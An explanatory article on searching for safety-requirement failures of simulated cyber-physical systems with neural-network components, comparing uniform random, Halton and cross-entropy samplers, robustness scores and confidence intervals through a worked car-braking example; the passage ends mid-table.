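# Search strategies for finding failures of learned systems in simulation: random, Halton, cross-entropy, annealing, Bayesian and bandit sampling

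## Falsification by simulation, scenario parameters and samplers

Falsification is the search for an input or scenario under which a simulated system violates a formal requirement. Engineers apply it to cyber-physical systems, where software controls a physical object such as a car, an aircraft or a gearbox. Many of these systems now contain a learned component, typically a neural network that estimates from a camera image where the vehicle is or what is in front of it. Formal verification can prove properties of small networks, but in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) judge networks with millions of parameters generally too large for it. Tests with real vehicles can be too dangerous while a system is in development.

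Falsification searches for a counterexample, a simulated run that violates the requirement, instead of trying to prove the system safe. It treats the system as a black box, so an engineer can set the conditions and observe what happens without knowing how the system works inside. If the search finds a counterexample, the engineer can use the settings that produced it to replay the run and look for the cause. A search that finds none is much less useful. It raises confidence somewhat, and more so the more conditions it has tried, but it never proves the system safe.

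Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) report in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* that a single driving simulation can take a minute or more. At one minute each, 1,500 simulations take 25 hours and cover only a tiny fraction of the possible settings. Much therefore depends on the sampler, the algorithm that picks the next setting to simulate.

### The falsification loop

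VerifAI, an open-source toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates the loop well because it lets the user switch between several samplers in one program. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) describe four modules in *VERIFAI*: a description of the settings to search, a set of samplers, a monitor that checks the requirement, and tools for analyzing the counterexamples. The simulator runs outside VerifAI and connects to it as a client, so a user can attach a different simulator without changing the samplers.

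One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The sampler picks a value for every setting, for example a speed, a starting position and a time of day.
2. VerifAI sends these values to the simulator, which builds the scene and runs the closed-loop system. The rendered camera image goes into the network, the network's estimate goes to the controller, the controller moves the vehicle, and the movement changes the next image.
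3. The simulator returns a record of positions, speeds and other quantities over time, and the monitor computes a score from it.
4. VerifAI stores the settings and the score in a table, with counterexamples kept apart from safe runs.
5. The sampler picks again. Some samplers consult the stored scores at this point and others ignore them.

The user decides when the search stops. The sample configuration in VerifAI's *Basic Usage* sets a budget of 1,000 simulation runs. The user also sets the score below which a run counts as a violation.

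Testing the whole closed loop rather than the network alone avoids the need for a formal specification of perception, which Dreossi and colleagues consider extremely difficult, if not impossible, to write. No one has a formula for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. A requirement on the vehicle, such as "stay at least 5 meters from other cars", is much easier to write. It also filters out harmless mistakes, since a network can misjudge a distance for a moment without the car hitting anything.

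### Scenario parameters instead of pixels

A scenario parameter is a meaningful quantity that configures a simulation, also called a semantic parameter or abstract feature. The parameter space is the set of all allowed combinations of parameter values. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) uses six parameters to test TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera: two for the starting position and one each for heading, cloud type, rain and time of day. These six values determine a 30-second run, although each camera frame in the run contains far more than six numbers. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) searches over driving parameters such as the speed of another car (7 to 10 m/s in one scenario) and how hard the tested car brakes.

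Work on adversarial examples searches pixels directly for small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. Fremont and colleagues object that a pixel-level failure may not correspond to anything a camera would record, whereas their own counterexamples could easily arise in the real world. One of them involved the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture on clear afternoons. Scenario parameters also make failures easier to diagnose. An engineer can plot the score against the time of day to see when the system performs badly, which is hard to do with a few hundred thousand pixel values.

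The search can find only failures that the chosen parameters can express. In one of Dreossi and colleagues' driving tests, a car had to steer around traffic cones in front of a disabled vehicle, and it crashed because the network misclassified the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange. The vehicle's color was one of the search parameters. If it had been fixed at gray, no sampler would have found this failure.

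VerifAI users specify the parameter space either as a list of ranges and categories or as a program in Scenic, a language for describing scenes with random elements. A Scenic program originally defined a fixed probability distribution, so a sampler had nothing to adjust. Fremont and colleagues added parameters that an outside sampler can set, so a program can draw the colors of two cars at random and let a search algorithm choose the distance between them.

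### The robustness score

Engineers usually write the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities behave over time. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) and Metric Temporal Logic (MTL) are the two in common use here. A formula in either one is true or false of a given run, and it also has a robustness score, ρ, that measures the margin by which the run satisfies the requirement (a positive score) or violates it (a negative score).

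The smallest building block is an inequality h ≥ 0, where h is some quantity computed from the state of the simulation. Its score at a given moment is simply the value of h. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard rules for building up from there:

| Requirement | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| not A | −ρ(A) |
| A and B | the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
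| always A, during an interval | the smallest value of ρ(A) in the interval |
| eventually A, during an interval | the largest value of ρ(A) in the interval |

Corso and colleagues give an aviation requirement that illustrates the first three rules. Two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. As a formula, this is "always not (dₕ < 500 and dᵥ < 100)", where dₕ and dᵥ are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet. The "and" gives the smaller of 500 − dₕ and 100 − dᵥ. The "not" flips the sign, which gives the larger of dₕ − 500 and dᵥ − 100. The "always" takes the lowest value over the flight. If the aircraft are 800 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically at some moment, the score for that moment is 300, because the horizontal distance alone keeps them safe.

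Rules can nest. TaxiNet has to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centerline, and the score for this "always" requirement is 1.5 minus the largest deviation in the run. When the aircraft starts well off the line, the requirement becomes "eventually, within 10 seconds, always within 1.5 m". Each moment in the first ten seconds then has a value, which is the smallest margin from that moment on, and the score is the largest of these values. A later moment has fewer moments after it that could lower its value, so second 10 always has the largest. The score is therefore 1.5 minus the largest deviation after second 10, and earlier behavior doesn't affect it directly.

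Given a score ρ, falsification becomes a minimization problem. The sampler searches for parameters that make ρ small, and any point with ρ below zero is a counterexample, even if it isn't the true minimum. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated car with an automatic transmission, whose speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Ten numbers set the throttle and brake over time. With full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6 in that time and scores about 0.4. With full throttle all the way, it reaches 120.2 and scores about −0.2, which makes that run a counterexample. A pass-or-fail check would not distinguish the first run from one that stayed far below the limit. The score identifies the first run as a near miss, so a search can try similar parameters next. Every score-guided method relies on near misses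 lying close to failures in the parameter space, which is not the case for some requirements and systems.

The function is still hard to minimize. Each evaluation requires a simulation. The min and max operations put kinks in the function, making it non-smooth, and the system itself may add jumps. The function is also generally non-convex, so a search that moves steadily downhill can end at a local minimum that is not the lowest one, or that is not a violation.

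### A braking example

An invented case is small enough to work out by hand. A car travels at speed v, between 5 and 25 m/s, when an obstacle appears at distance d, between 30 and 100 m. The car reacts after 0.5 s and then brakes at 8 m/s². It covers 0.5v meters before it brakes and v²/16 meters while braking. The requirement is that the gap to the obstacle always stays positive, so the score is the gap at standstill:

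ρ = d − 0.5v − v²/16

(For the score to go below zero the simulation has to let the car run on past the obstacle. One that froze at the moment of impact would return zero for every crash, light or heavy.)

At 20 m/s and 60 m, the car stops 25 m short, so ρ = 25. At 20 m/s and 30 m, ρ = −5, so this point is a counterexample. Below about 18.3 m/s, the car stops in time from any allowed distance. The failure region, the set of points that yield counterexamples, is therefore a small wedge in the corner of the parameter space where speed is high and distance is short. It fills about 5% of the space, but its size depends on how the requirement is worded. VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies* describes a similar exercise, included with the tool, in which a car must keep 5 meters from objects in front and the search varies the distance to an obstacle. With that 5-meter margin, the wedge in the invented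 example would grow to nearly 8% of the space.

This landscape is easy to search because going faster or starting closer always lowers the score, so every downhill path leads to the failure corner. Two small changes make it harder. First, suppose a neural network has to detect the obstacle and takes one second longer at dusk. At 20 m/s and 50 m, the score then drops from 15 to −5 when the time of day crosses some threshold, and the scores on the bright side of the threshold can't be used to predict the drop.

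Or suppose the engineers also object to needless early stops, and add that the car must eventually come within 60 m of the obstacle. By the rules above, the score becomes the smaller of ρ and 60 − ρ. This score has a kink wherever ρ equals 30, and it has two failure regions, one with crashes and one with cars that stop much too early. A search that starts at 10 m/s and 50 m and only moves downhill will move toward slower cars and more distant obstacles. It ends with a valid counterexample, a car that halts 96 m short of the obstacle, but never comes near the crashes.

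In both versions a human can see the answer from the formula, but the sampler has only the scores of the points simulated so far.

### Passive and active samplers

Dreossi and colleagues divide samplers by whether they use those scores. A passive sampler ignores the results of earlier simulations, so an engineer could list every point before the first run. An active sampler uses the results to choose the next point. In VerifAI, an active sampler therefore needs a monitor. With a passive sampler, the monitor is optional and only fills in the table.

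*Search Techniques*, in VerifAI's current documentation, lists two passive samplers, uniform random and Halton (a fixed sequence that spreads points evenly), and three active ones: cross-entropy, simulated annealing and Bayesian optimization. Viswanadha and colleagues added another active sampler, based on the multi-armed bandit problem, but the list omits it.

The sources disagree about whether simulated annealing is passive or active. Dreossi and colleagues call it passive in both their 2019 preprint and the version published at a conference that year, whereas the current documentation calls it active. "Active" is correct, at least for the standard algorithm, because it needs feedback from the simulation to compare a new point's score with the current one's and decide whether to move there.

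### Two measures of success

Most samplers involve chance, so a single search is weak evidence of how well one performs. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify such systems, has each falsification tool repeat its search ten times per requirement, using at most 1,500 simulations per search. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe the two measures used in this protocol. The falsification rate is the share of searches that find a counterexample within the simulation limit. The second measure is the mean number of simulations needed to find a counterexample, counting only successful searches. The organizers leave out computing time because the participants use different machines.

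The mean number of simulations is misleading on its own because it covers only successful searches. On one requirement of the Chasing Cars benchmark, the language-model-based tool of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues succeeded in five searches out of ten and needed 58.6 simulations on average. FReaK, which fits a quick-to-run model of the system and searches that model, succeeded in all ten and needed 176.7. The first tool's searches were capped at 100 simulations to save money, so a search that would have succeeded on the 300th simulation counted as a failure and was left out of the mean. Restarting that tool after each failed search would take about 159 simulations per counterexample (58.6 plus, on average, one failed search of 100), which is close to FReaK's figure, and ten searches are too few to separate the two. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues rank tools by falsification rate first and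 use the mean only to break ties.

Both numbers depend on how a sampler allocates its simulations, and there are four broad approaches. Uniform random and Halton sampling cover the space. Cross-entropy sampling and simulated annealing use the score to move toward settings that resemble the worst runs so far. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model of the score, which is faster to run than the simulator, and uses it to decide where to simulate next. Bandit methods divide simulations between new regions and those that have already produced failures.

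## Covering the parameter space: uniform random and Halton sampling

A passive sampler does not use the robustness score, so a misleading score cannot affect which conditions it samples. It needs only a pass or fail result for each run. In the braking example, if the network is slow to react at dusk, the sudden drop in the score does not change how often the sampler picks dusk.

A passive sampler's points are fixed before the first run, so an engineer can split them among all the free machines. An active sampler can also run in parallel, but it must then pick some points without the results of unfinished runs. Viswanadha and colleagues ran both kinds on five simulator processes at once and completed roughly three to five times as many simulations in the same time. A passive sampler's runs also remain useful when the requirement changes. If the engineers decide after 1,000 simulations that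 the car must stay 5 meters from the obstacle, they can rescore the stored runs. The sample is as good for the new requirement as for the old one, whereas an active sampler's runs cluster where the old score was low.

Dreossi and colleagues recommend passive samplers for collecting diverse counterexamples, for instance to retrain a network on them, and active samplers for producing many similar counterexamples quickly. The two-sided version of the braking example, in which the car must neither crash nor stop much too early, shows the difference. Early stops fill about 25% of that parameter space and crashes about 5%. Uniform sampling finds both, and about one counterexample in six is a crash, whereas a search that only moves downhill can get stuck among the early stops and never find a crash.

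All of this holds for any passive sampler. Independent random draws also have the advantage that the number of failures among them has a known probability distribution.

### Uniform random sampling

The sampler makes every draw independently. For a numeric parameter, it draws a number u between 0 and 1 and scales it to the parameter's range. In the braking example, the speed is 5 + 20u m/s, and a separate draw of u gives a distance of 30 + 70u m. For a parameter with categories, such as cloud type, the sampler picks each category with equal probability.

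Let p be the fraction of the parameter space that the failure region fills. Each uniform random draw then has probability p of being a counterexample, independent of earlier draws. The probability that n draws all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Summing this over n = 0, 1, 2, … gives 1/p, the mean number of draws needed to find the first failure.

The wedge in the braking example has p = 0.0496. A random search therefore needs about 20 simulations on average. Half of all searches succeed within 14, and it takes 59 to be 95% sure of at least one failure. The picture changes quickly as failures become rarer:

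| Share of the space that fails | Mean number of simulations to first failure | Simulations for a 95% chance of a failure | Chance of a failure within 1,500 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (about the braking example) | 20 | 59 | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 78% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 29,956 | 14% |

The last column uses the budget of 1,500 that ARCH-COMP allows. At one minute per simulation, the mean wait in the bottom row is about a week. This is why Corso and colleagues call random search the naive approach and say it is inefficient or even intractable when counterexamples are rare.

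These formulas do not depend on the number of parameters. Adding the obstacle's color to the braking example would make the space larger without slowing the search, so long as the color has no effect on the car. The search slows down when a failure occurs only if several parameters are unfavorable at once. If ten parameters must each be in the worse half of their range, p falls to 1 in 1,024.

### What a count of failures shows

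An engineer doesn't know p and has to infer it from the runs. If x of n independent runs fail, x/n is the natural estimate, and a confidence interval says how far off it might be. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, a 2013 paper on sample sizes, calls the Clopper–Pearson interval by far the most widely used exact one. It consists of all the values of p that the observed count doesn't rule out. For 95% confidence, the lower limit L and the upper limit U solve two equations, which *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) gives in this form:

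- Pr(x or more failures in n runs, if p = L) = 2.5%
- Pr(x or fewer failures in n runs, if p = U) = 2.5%

If p were lower than L, the probability of a count of x or more would be below 2.5%, and if p were higher than U, the probability of a count of x or fewer would be below 2.5%. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives L as the 2.5% quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1, and U as the 97.5% quantile of one with parameters x + 1 and n − x. Standard statistics packages compute both.

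The exact interval contains the true p in at least 95% of repeated experiments, whatever the value of p. Exact intervals are wider than the best approximate ones, so they need more runs to become equally narrow.

For VerifAI's cart-pole test, Dreossi and colleagues trained a neural network for 100,000 episodes to balance an upright pole on a cart by moving the cart left and right, a standard exercise for learned controllers. They then varied the cart's starting position and rotation, and the pole's mass and length. A run failed if the cart moved too far or the pole tilted too much, with limits close to the usual 2.4 m and 12 degrees. Of 1,000 sampled settings, 38 failed, which gives an estimated failure rate of 3.8% and a Clopper–Pearson interval of about 2.7% to 5.2%. At the estimated rate, a random search would take about 26 simulations on average to find a failure.

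The caption to this result calls the settings randomly sampled, but according to the accompanying text, the training reward guided the sampling. If the reward did influence which settings came next, the draws weren't independent, and the 3.8% describes the settings the sampler favored rather than the parameter space as a whole. Either way, an apparently robust controller failed in dozens of settings.

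Even with independent draws, p depends on the ranges the engineer chose. Extending the distance in the braking example from 100 m to 170 m would halve p without making the car any safer on the road, because it would add only safe runs.

When no run fails, the lower limit is zero and only the upper limit, U, matters. The usual choice is to put the whole 5% on the upper side, so that U solves (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05 and is about 3/n. After 59 clean runs, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that less than about 5% of the space fails, and after 1,500 clean runs, less than 0.2%. A smaller failure region may still exist. Corso and colleagues give a different bound for this case, 2·exp(−2np²), from Hoeffding's inequality, but it is far looser. For p = 5% and 59 runs it is about 1.5, which is useless as a limit on a probability, and it falls below 0.05 only after 738 runs.

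### Building the Halton sequence

Among 20 independent random draws, some points will land very close together while larger areas stay empty, and a simulation that nearly repeats an earlier one seems wasteful. The Halton sequence, introduced in 1960, avoids this clumping by placing points according to a fixed rule.

To get the i-th value for a parameter, write i in some base, reverse the digits and put them behind the point. In base 2, the number 6 is 110, which becomes 0.011, or 3/8. The last digit of i changes fastest as i counts up, and after the reversal it has the most weight, so successive values jump back and forth across the range: 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, and so on. Each parameter gets its own prime base, so the first uses base 2, the second base 3, the third base 5. Here is the sequence for the braking example, with base 2 for the speed and base 3 for the distance:

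| i | Base 2, reversed | Base 3, reversed | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 = 1/2 | 0.1 = 1/3 | 15.0 | 53.3 | 31.8 |
| 2 | 0.01 = 1/4 | 0.2 = 2/3 | 10.0 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| 3 | 0.11 = 3/4 | 0.01 = 1/9 | 20.0 | 37.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.001 = 1/8 | 0.11 = 4/9 | 7.5 | 61.1 | 53.8 |
| 5 | 0.101 = 5/8 | 0.21 = 7/9 | 17.5 | 84.4 | 56.6 |
| 6 | 0.011 = 3/8 | 0.02 = 2/9 | 12.5 | 45.6 | 29.5 |

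If the speed range is divided into halves and the distance range into thirds, each of the six resulting cells contains exactly one of these six points. Owen and Pan (2023), in *Gain coefficients for scrambled Halton points*, explain that when the first range is divided into 2ᵃ equal parts and the second into 3ᵇ, any 2ᵃ·3ᵇ consecutive points include exactly one in each cell. This works because 2 and 3 have no common factor, so every combination of remainders from dividing a point's index by 2ᵃ and by 3ᵇ occurs once in each cycle of 2ᵃ·3ᵇ points.

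A Halton search can stop after any number of simulations and still have covered the whole space at roughly uniform density. A full grid covers the space just as evenly, but the engineer has to fix its spacing in advance, and stopping halfway through leaves half the space untested.

### Discrepancy, dispersion and the rate

Dispersion is one of two measures of how well a set of points fills a space, once every parameter is scaled to run from 0 to 1. It is the radius of the largest ball that fits into the space without containing a point. Dispersion matters for falsification because any failure region that can hold a larger ball must contain at least one of the points, though a thin or tiny region can still contain none. Corso and colleagues note that dispersion is hard to compute in many dimensions, so testers have used an average over a grid instead.

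Discrepancy compares the share of points in a region with the share of the space that the region fills. *A randomized Halton algorithm in R* (Owen, 2017) defines the most common version, the star discrepancy, as the largest difference between the two shares over all boxes with one corner at the origin. If such a box fills a fifth of the space but contains a quarter of the points, the star discrepancy is at least 0.05.

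The star discrepancy of n Halton points in d parameters shrinks at least as fast as (log n)ᵈ/n, up to a constant factor. The typical error of an average over n independent random draws shrinks like 1/√n. Because n eventually grows much faster than any power of log n, the Halton rate is better for large n. Doubling the number of Halton points then nearly halves the bound on their discrepancy, while halving the typical error of random sampling takes four times as many draws.

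Halton sampling's theoretical advantage can take a very large number of simulations to appear. With 1,000 simulations and two parameters, (log n)ᵈ/n is about 0.05 and 1/√n is about 0.03, so the formula doesn't favor Halton. With six parameters it gives 109, which is uninformative because discrepancy can't exceed 1. Ignoring constants, the formula for six parameters drops below 1/√n only at around 10²⁰ simulations. Owen points out that results are usually better in practice, because the formula covers the worst possible function and real functions often depend mostly on a few inputs at a time. In his tests, randomized Halton points were thousands of times as efficient as random draws for estimating some averages and barely better for others.

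Another limitation of this theory is that the discrepancy bounds the error of an average only for functions whose total variation, in the sense of Hardy and Krause, is finite. In a search for failures, the function equals 1 at failures and 0 everywhere else. Its variation is infinite if the border between the two regions is slanted or curved, as it is for the braking wedge. The share of failures among Halton points still approaches p as n grows, but the theorem gives no rate for this convergence and doesn't bound how many points it takes to find the first failure.

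### How soon Halton points find the failure

In the braking example, the first Halton point that fails is number 27, at 21.9 m/s and 30.9 m, with a score of about −10. The third and fifteenth points come close, with scores of 2.8 and 1.0, but a passive sampler does not use near misses to choose later points. A random search needs 20 simulations on average to find a failure and runs 26 without finding one about 27% of the time, so Halton does a little worse here than a typical random search.

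If we swap the bases, using 3 for the speed and 2 for the distance, the first failure comes at the eighth point, even though the car and the evenness of the points haven't changed. How soon the search finds a small failure region depends on where that region lies relative to the early points, which the engineer can't know beforehand.

Even spacing could at best roughly halve the average wait for the first failure. If a sampler's points are individually uniform, as they are in a randomized Halton sequence, each point has probability p of failing, so the chance of at least one failure among the first n is at most n·p. In the braking example, this makes the mean wait at least 10.6 simulations, compared with 20 for independent draws. No arrangement of points can do better without using the scores or some other knowledge of where failures lie.

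Evenness does protect against very long waits. The rectangle with speeds of at least 22.5 m/s and distances below 37.8 m lies inside the failure region, and it contains one cell of the grid that divides speed into 8 parts and distance into 9. Any 72 consecutive Halton points include one in that cell, and therefore a failure. A random search has a 2.6% chance of missing 72 times in a row. However, an engineer who is still searching doesn't know enough about the failure region to state this guarantee.

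The Halton points estimate p well. The first 100 contain four failures, at points 27, 39, 63 and 99, close to the expected five.

### Many parameters: alignment, scrambling and other designs

Halton sampling at first covers pairs of parameters with large bases poorly. The 20th and 21st parameters use bases 71 and 73, so for the first 70 points, the i-th point has the values i/71 and i/73. These points lie on a line that is almost the diagonal. Owen gives the general rule that the first points lie on such a line as long as their number stays below the smaller base, and on a few parallel lines for some time after that. Owen and Pan note the same pattern for bases 101 and 103.

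Correlation between Halton coordinates can greatly delay a search. Suppose a system fails whenever its 20th parameter is in the upper half of its range and its 21st is in the lowest third. One sixth of the parameter space fails, so a random search needs six simulations on average to find a failure. In these two dimensions, the Halton points start on the diagonal and drift away from it by less than 3% of the range in each cycle of about 70 points, so the first point to reach the failure region is number 462. The probability that 461 random draws in a row would miss the region is less than 1 in 10³⁶.

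One remedy is to give the smallest bases to the parameters that probably matter most. Owen and Pan call this very valuable, but it requires some idea of which parameters those are. Scrambling is a more general remedy. It replaces each digit with another, according to a permutation of the possible digits, before the reversed number becomes a parameter value. In base 71, for example, 1 might become 40 and 2 might become 13. Every value still comes up once per cycle, so the spacing within each parameter remains even, but two parameters with different permutations no longer rise in step. Owen observes that shifting all points by a random amount doesn't help, because they still fall on a line.

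The Python package *QMCPy* (2025) generates scrambled sequences in a few lines of code. The example in its documentation produces 16 separately randomized sets of 1,024 points in 52 dimensions.

Sobol sequences avoid large bases by using base 2 for every parameter. They distinguish the parameters by recombining the binary digits of i differently for each. They work best when the number of points is a power of 2, and they are now more popular than Halton sequences. Owen and Pan compare scrambled versions of both with a third family, Faure sequences. For well-behaved functions in many dimensions, they would rank Sobol first, Halton second and Faure third, but the order reverses when they rank by the worst case. The worst cases for Sobol points are functions that flip sign rapidly from one small box to the next, which Owen and Pan consider extremely unrealistic in many settings. They suggest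 that scrambled Halton points may be a good compromise because they rank second both times.

Latin hypercube sampling guarantees even coverage only of each parameter separately. For 20 simulations, it divides each parameter's range into 20 equal intervals, uses every interval exactly once, and pairs the intervals of different parameters at random. In the braking example, exactly one of the 20 runs would have a speed between 24 and 25 m/s, and exactly one would have a distance below 33.5 m. Crashes depend on the combination of speed and distance, but whether the same run has both of these values is left to chance. The method suits problems in which the outcome depends mostly on individual parameters rather than on their combinations. It also requires choosing the number of simulations in advance, since a sample of 20 doesn't extend to a Latin hypercube of 30.

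### Halton points on a neural network's inputs

VerifAI includes a Halton sampler because its developers had found the sequence effective in earlier work on automatic emergency braking. That work, *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017), split the problem in two to reduce the number of simulations. It first analyzed the car without its neural network, once as though the network were always right and once as though it were always wrong. The network makes no difference where both versions crash or both avoid a crash. The paper calls the remaining cases a region of uncertainty, and it searched only that region for images that the network misclassifies. Classifying an image is much faster than simulating a drive, so sampling a thousand images takes little time.

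In the first of two case studies, the car drives toward a stationary vehicle. Radar measures the distance up to 30 m, and beyond that the system relies on a camera and an image classifier. The three parameters of the image were the other vehicle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. The researchers tested two well-known classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, at 1,000 points from a lattice sequence, another evenly spaced design. They then interpolated between the results to map where each network fails to detect a car. AlexNet tended to miss vehicles in the middle of the road.

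They then combined the map with the simulation of the car. At 25 mph and 40 m, with a dark image of a vehicle in the middle of the road, the score was −24.6, a crash. At 27 mph and 45 m, the score was −23.9, but it rose to 9.1 when the vehicle was moved to the side of the road, where AlexNet recognized it. The lattice points also revealed an isolated error by Inception-v3 among correct answers, but this error didn't matter because the vehicle was less than 5 m away, where the system doesn't use the camera.

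The second case study introduced Halton points, in a driving simulator from the online school Udacity. A small network recognized cows on the road with 95% accuracy on its validation images. The researchers varied the cow's sideways position by up to 4 m, its rotation and the amount of red in the picture, and sampled these three parameters once with a Halton sequence and once with a grid. Both samples showed a cluster of misclassified images in the same corner of the parameter space. One sample also contained an isolated failure elsewhere, but the researchers do not say which. In full simulations with the misclassified images, the car hit the cow in most cases.

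This is good evidence that a passive sampler can find a learned component's failures and show where they cluster, at least with three parameters and a test that takes little compute. The study didn't try uniform random sampling as a search method, so it provides no evidence that Halton points find failures sooner than random ones. Its argument for Halton over random draws was that low-discrepancy points cover the space quickly and evenly. This is true, but it doesn't establish how soon one of those points will reveal a failure.

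### Confidence intervals from Halton points

Viswanadha and colleagues used Halton points to sample scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA, then computed 95% confidence intervals for the probability that a random scenario is unsafe. They acknowledge that such intervals assume uniform random sampling, but justify using them by calling Halton points "an approximation of random sampling".

The approximation fails because Clopper–Pearson limits, like other intervals for a proportion, are based on how much the failure count varies from one sample to the next. An unscrambled Halton sequence with a fixed start gives the same points every time, and so the same count on a deterministic simulator. Without that variation, "95% of repeated experiments" has no meaning.

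Applying the Clopper–Pearson formula to Halton points is often harmless when there are few parameters. In the braking example, four failures in the first 100 Halton points give an interval from 1.1% to 9.9%, which includes the true share of 5.0%. The interval is probably wider than necessary, since evenly spread points tend to estimate a proportion better than random ones. The formula can be badly wrong when there are many parameters. In the invented system with 21 parameters, 461 Halton runs produce no failures, so the formula gives an upper limit of 0.8%, although the true share of failures is 16.7%.

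Viswanadha and colleagues also used the intervals to measure coverage. When they ran five processes instead of one, the intervals shrank to between 0.44 and 0.61 times their former width in seven driving scenarios, which they interpret as up to double the coverage of the search space. But the width depends only on the number of runs and the number of failures, so it would be the same if all the points lay in one corner of the space. The reported ratios are close to what the number of runs alone predicts. In the scenario with 5.04 times as many simulations, the predicted ratio is 1/√5.04, or 0.45, and the reported ratio is 0.44. In the one with 2.73 times as many, both are 0.61. The intervals confirm that parallel simulation is faster, but dispersion or discrepancy would have been the right measure of coverage.

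To get a valid error estimate for Halton points with little extra computation, Owen recommends randomizing the sequence several times independently and comparing the results. Instead of 1,000 consecutive points, an engineer would run ten separately scrambled sets of 100 and record the share of failures in each. The mean m of the ten shares estimates p, and their spread shows how accurate m is. If the shares are p₁ to p₁₀, the estimated variance of m is the sum of (pᵣ − m)² divided by 10 × 9. Scrambling also bounds the variance. A formula that Owen and Pan derive implies that, with six parameters, the variance is at most about 2.6 times that of independent draws, whatever the failure region looks like.

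The method breaks down when no run fails. All ten shares are then zero, so their spread is zero, and the formula gives a failure probability of zero with zero error. An engineer who expects to find no counterexample but still wants to bound the failure probability is better off using independent random draws and the 3/n limit.

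## Search guided by the robustness score: cross-entropy and simulated annealing

In the braking example, the third Halton point missed a crash by 2.8 m and the fifteenth by 1.0 m. After each, the sequence went back to slower cars and more distant obstacles, although a few more runs at slightly higher speeds would have produced a crash. Engineers who prefer score-guided search consider this wasteful, because the monitor already computes the score and they could use it to concentrate the remaining runs around the worst ones so far.

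Cross-entropy sampling and simulated annealing also need almost no computation beyond running the simulations. Cross-entropy sampling mostly involves counting, and simulated annealing involves comparing two scores. In *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011) timed searches of 1,000 simulations on a model of an automatic transmission. On a requirement that no search violated, the searches averaged 93 seconds with an annealing-style method and 92 seconds with uniform random sampling. That difference would be negligible with a driving simulator that takes a minute per run.

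### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method keeps a probability distribution over the parameter space and shifts it toward the settings that gave the worst runs. One round goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of points from the current distribution, which is usually uniform at the start, and simulate them.
2. Sort the points by score and keep the lowest-scoring share, known as the elite.
3. Fit a new distribution to the elite.
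4. Mix the new distribution with the old one. This step, called smoothing, keeps a single unusual batch from deciding where the search goes.
5. Repeat until a run violates the requirement or the budget runs out.

The Python optimization package optymus, for example, draws 50 points per round by default, keeps the best 20% and uses a smoothing factor of 0.7. By the usual convention, this gives the new fit 70% of the weight and the old distribution 30%. With these settings, 1,500 simulations would allow 30 rounds.

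According to Brownlee, in *Cross-Entropy Method*, the technique began as a way to estimate the probabilities of rare events, and researchers later adapted it to optimization. This origin explains step 3. Let q be the original distribution over the parameter space, and let p be the probability that a point drawn from q fails. An ideal sampler would draw only failures, in the proportions in which q produces them:

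g(x) = q(x)/p if ρ(x) < 0, and g(x) = 0 otherwise

Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards (2012), in *Cross entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking*, aim for the same distribution when they estimate how often a random system breaks a requirement. Nobody can draw from g directly, because that would require knowing which points fail. The method therefore takes a family of distributions f that are easy to draw from, with adjustable numbers θ, and looks for the member closest to g. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where E stands for an average over points drawn from g:

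D = E[log g(x)] − E[log f(x; θ)]

The first term doesn't contain θ, so minimizing D means maximizing the average of log f(x; θ) over the failures. The negative of this average, −E[log f(x; θ)], is the cross-entropy that gives the method its name.

A search has only a sample of failures, so it maximizes the sum of log f(x; θ) over the failures it has found. This is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting. If f is a normal distribution, the best θ is the mean and variance of those failures. If f divides a range into buckets and gives bucket k the probability θₖ, the sum is n₁ log θ₁ + n₂ log θ₂ + …, where nₖ counts the failures in bucket k. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the sum is largest when nₖ/θₖ is the same for every bucket, which makes each bucket's new probability its share of the failures.

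The first batch often contains no failures, so a practical search fits the distribution to the elite instead, which can include near misses. It replaces the limit ρ < 0 with the score of the last point in the elite, and this limit drops from round to round as the batches get worse for the car. In later rounds, the points come from f instead of q, and the exact formula multiplies each one by q(x)/f(x; θ) to correct for the search visiting some areas more often. Searches meant only to find a failure usually drop these weights, but this has a side effect when there are several failure regions.

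### One update on the braking example

Take the first 20 Halton points as the opening batch, though 20 random draws would do just as well. None of them is a crash. The elite, at 20%, consists of these four:

| Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 23.8 | 48.1 | 1.0 |
| 20.0 | 37.8 | 2.8 |
| 16.3 | 32.6 | 8.0 |
| 20.6 | 58.5 | 21.6 |

Now divide each range into five buckets, which all start with a probability of 0.2. A bucket's new probability is 0.7 times its share of the elite plus 0.3 times 0.2:

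| Speed bucket (m/s) | Elite share | New probability | Distance bucket (m) | Elite share | New probability |
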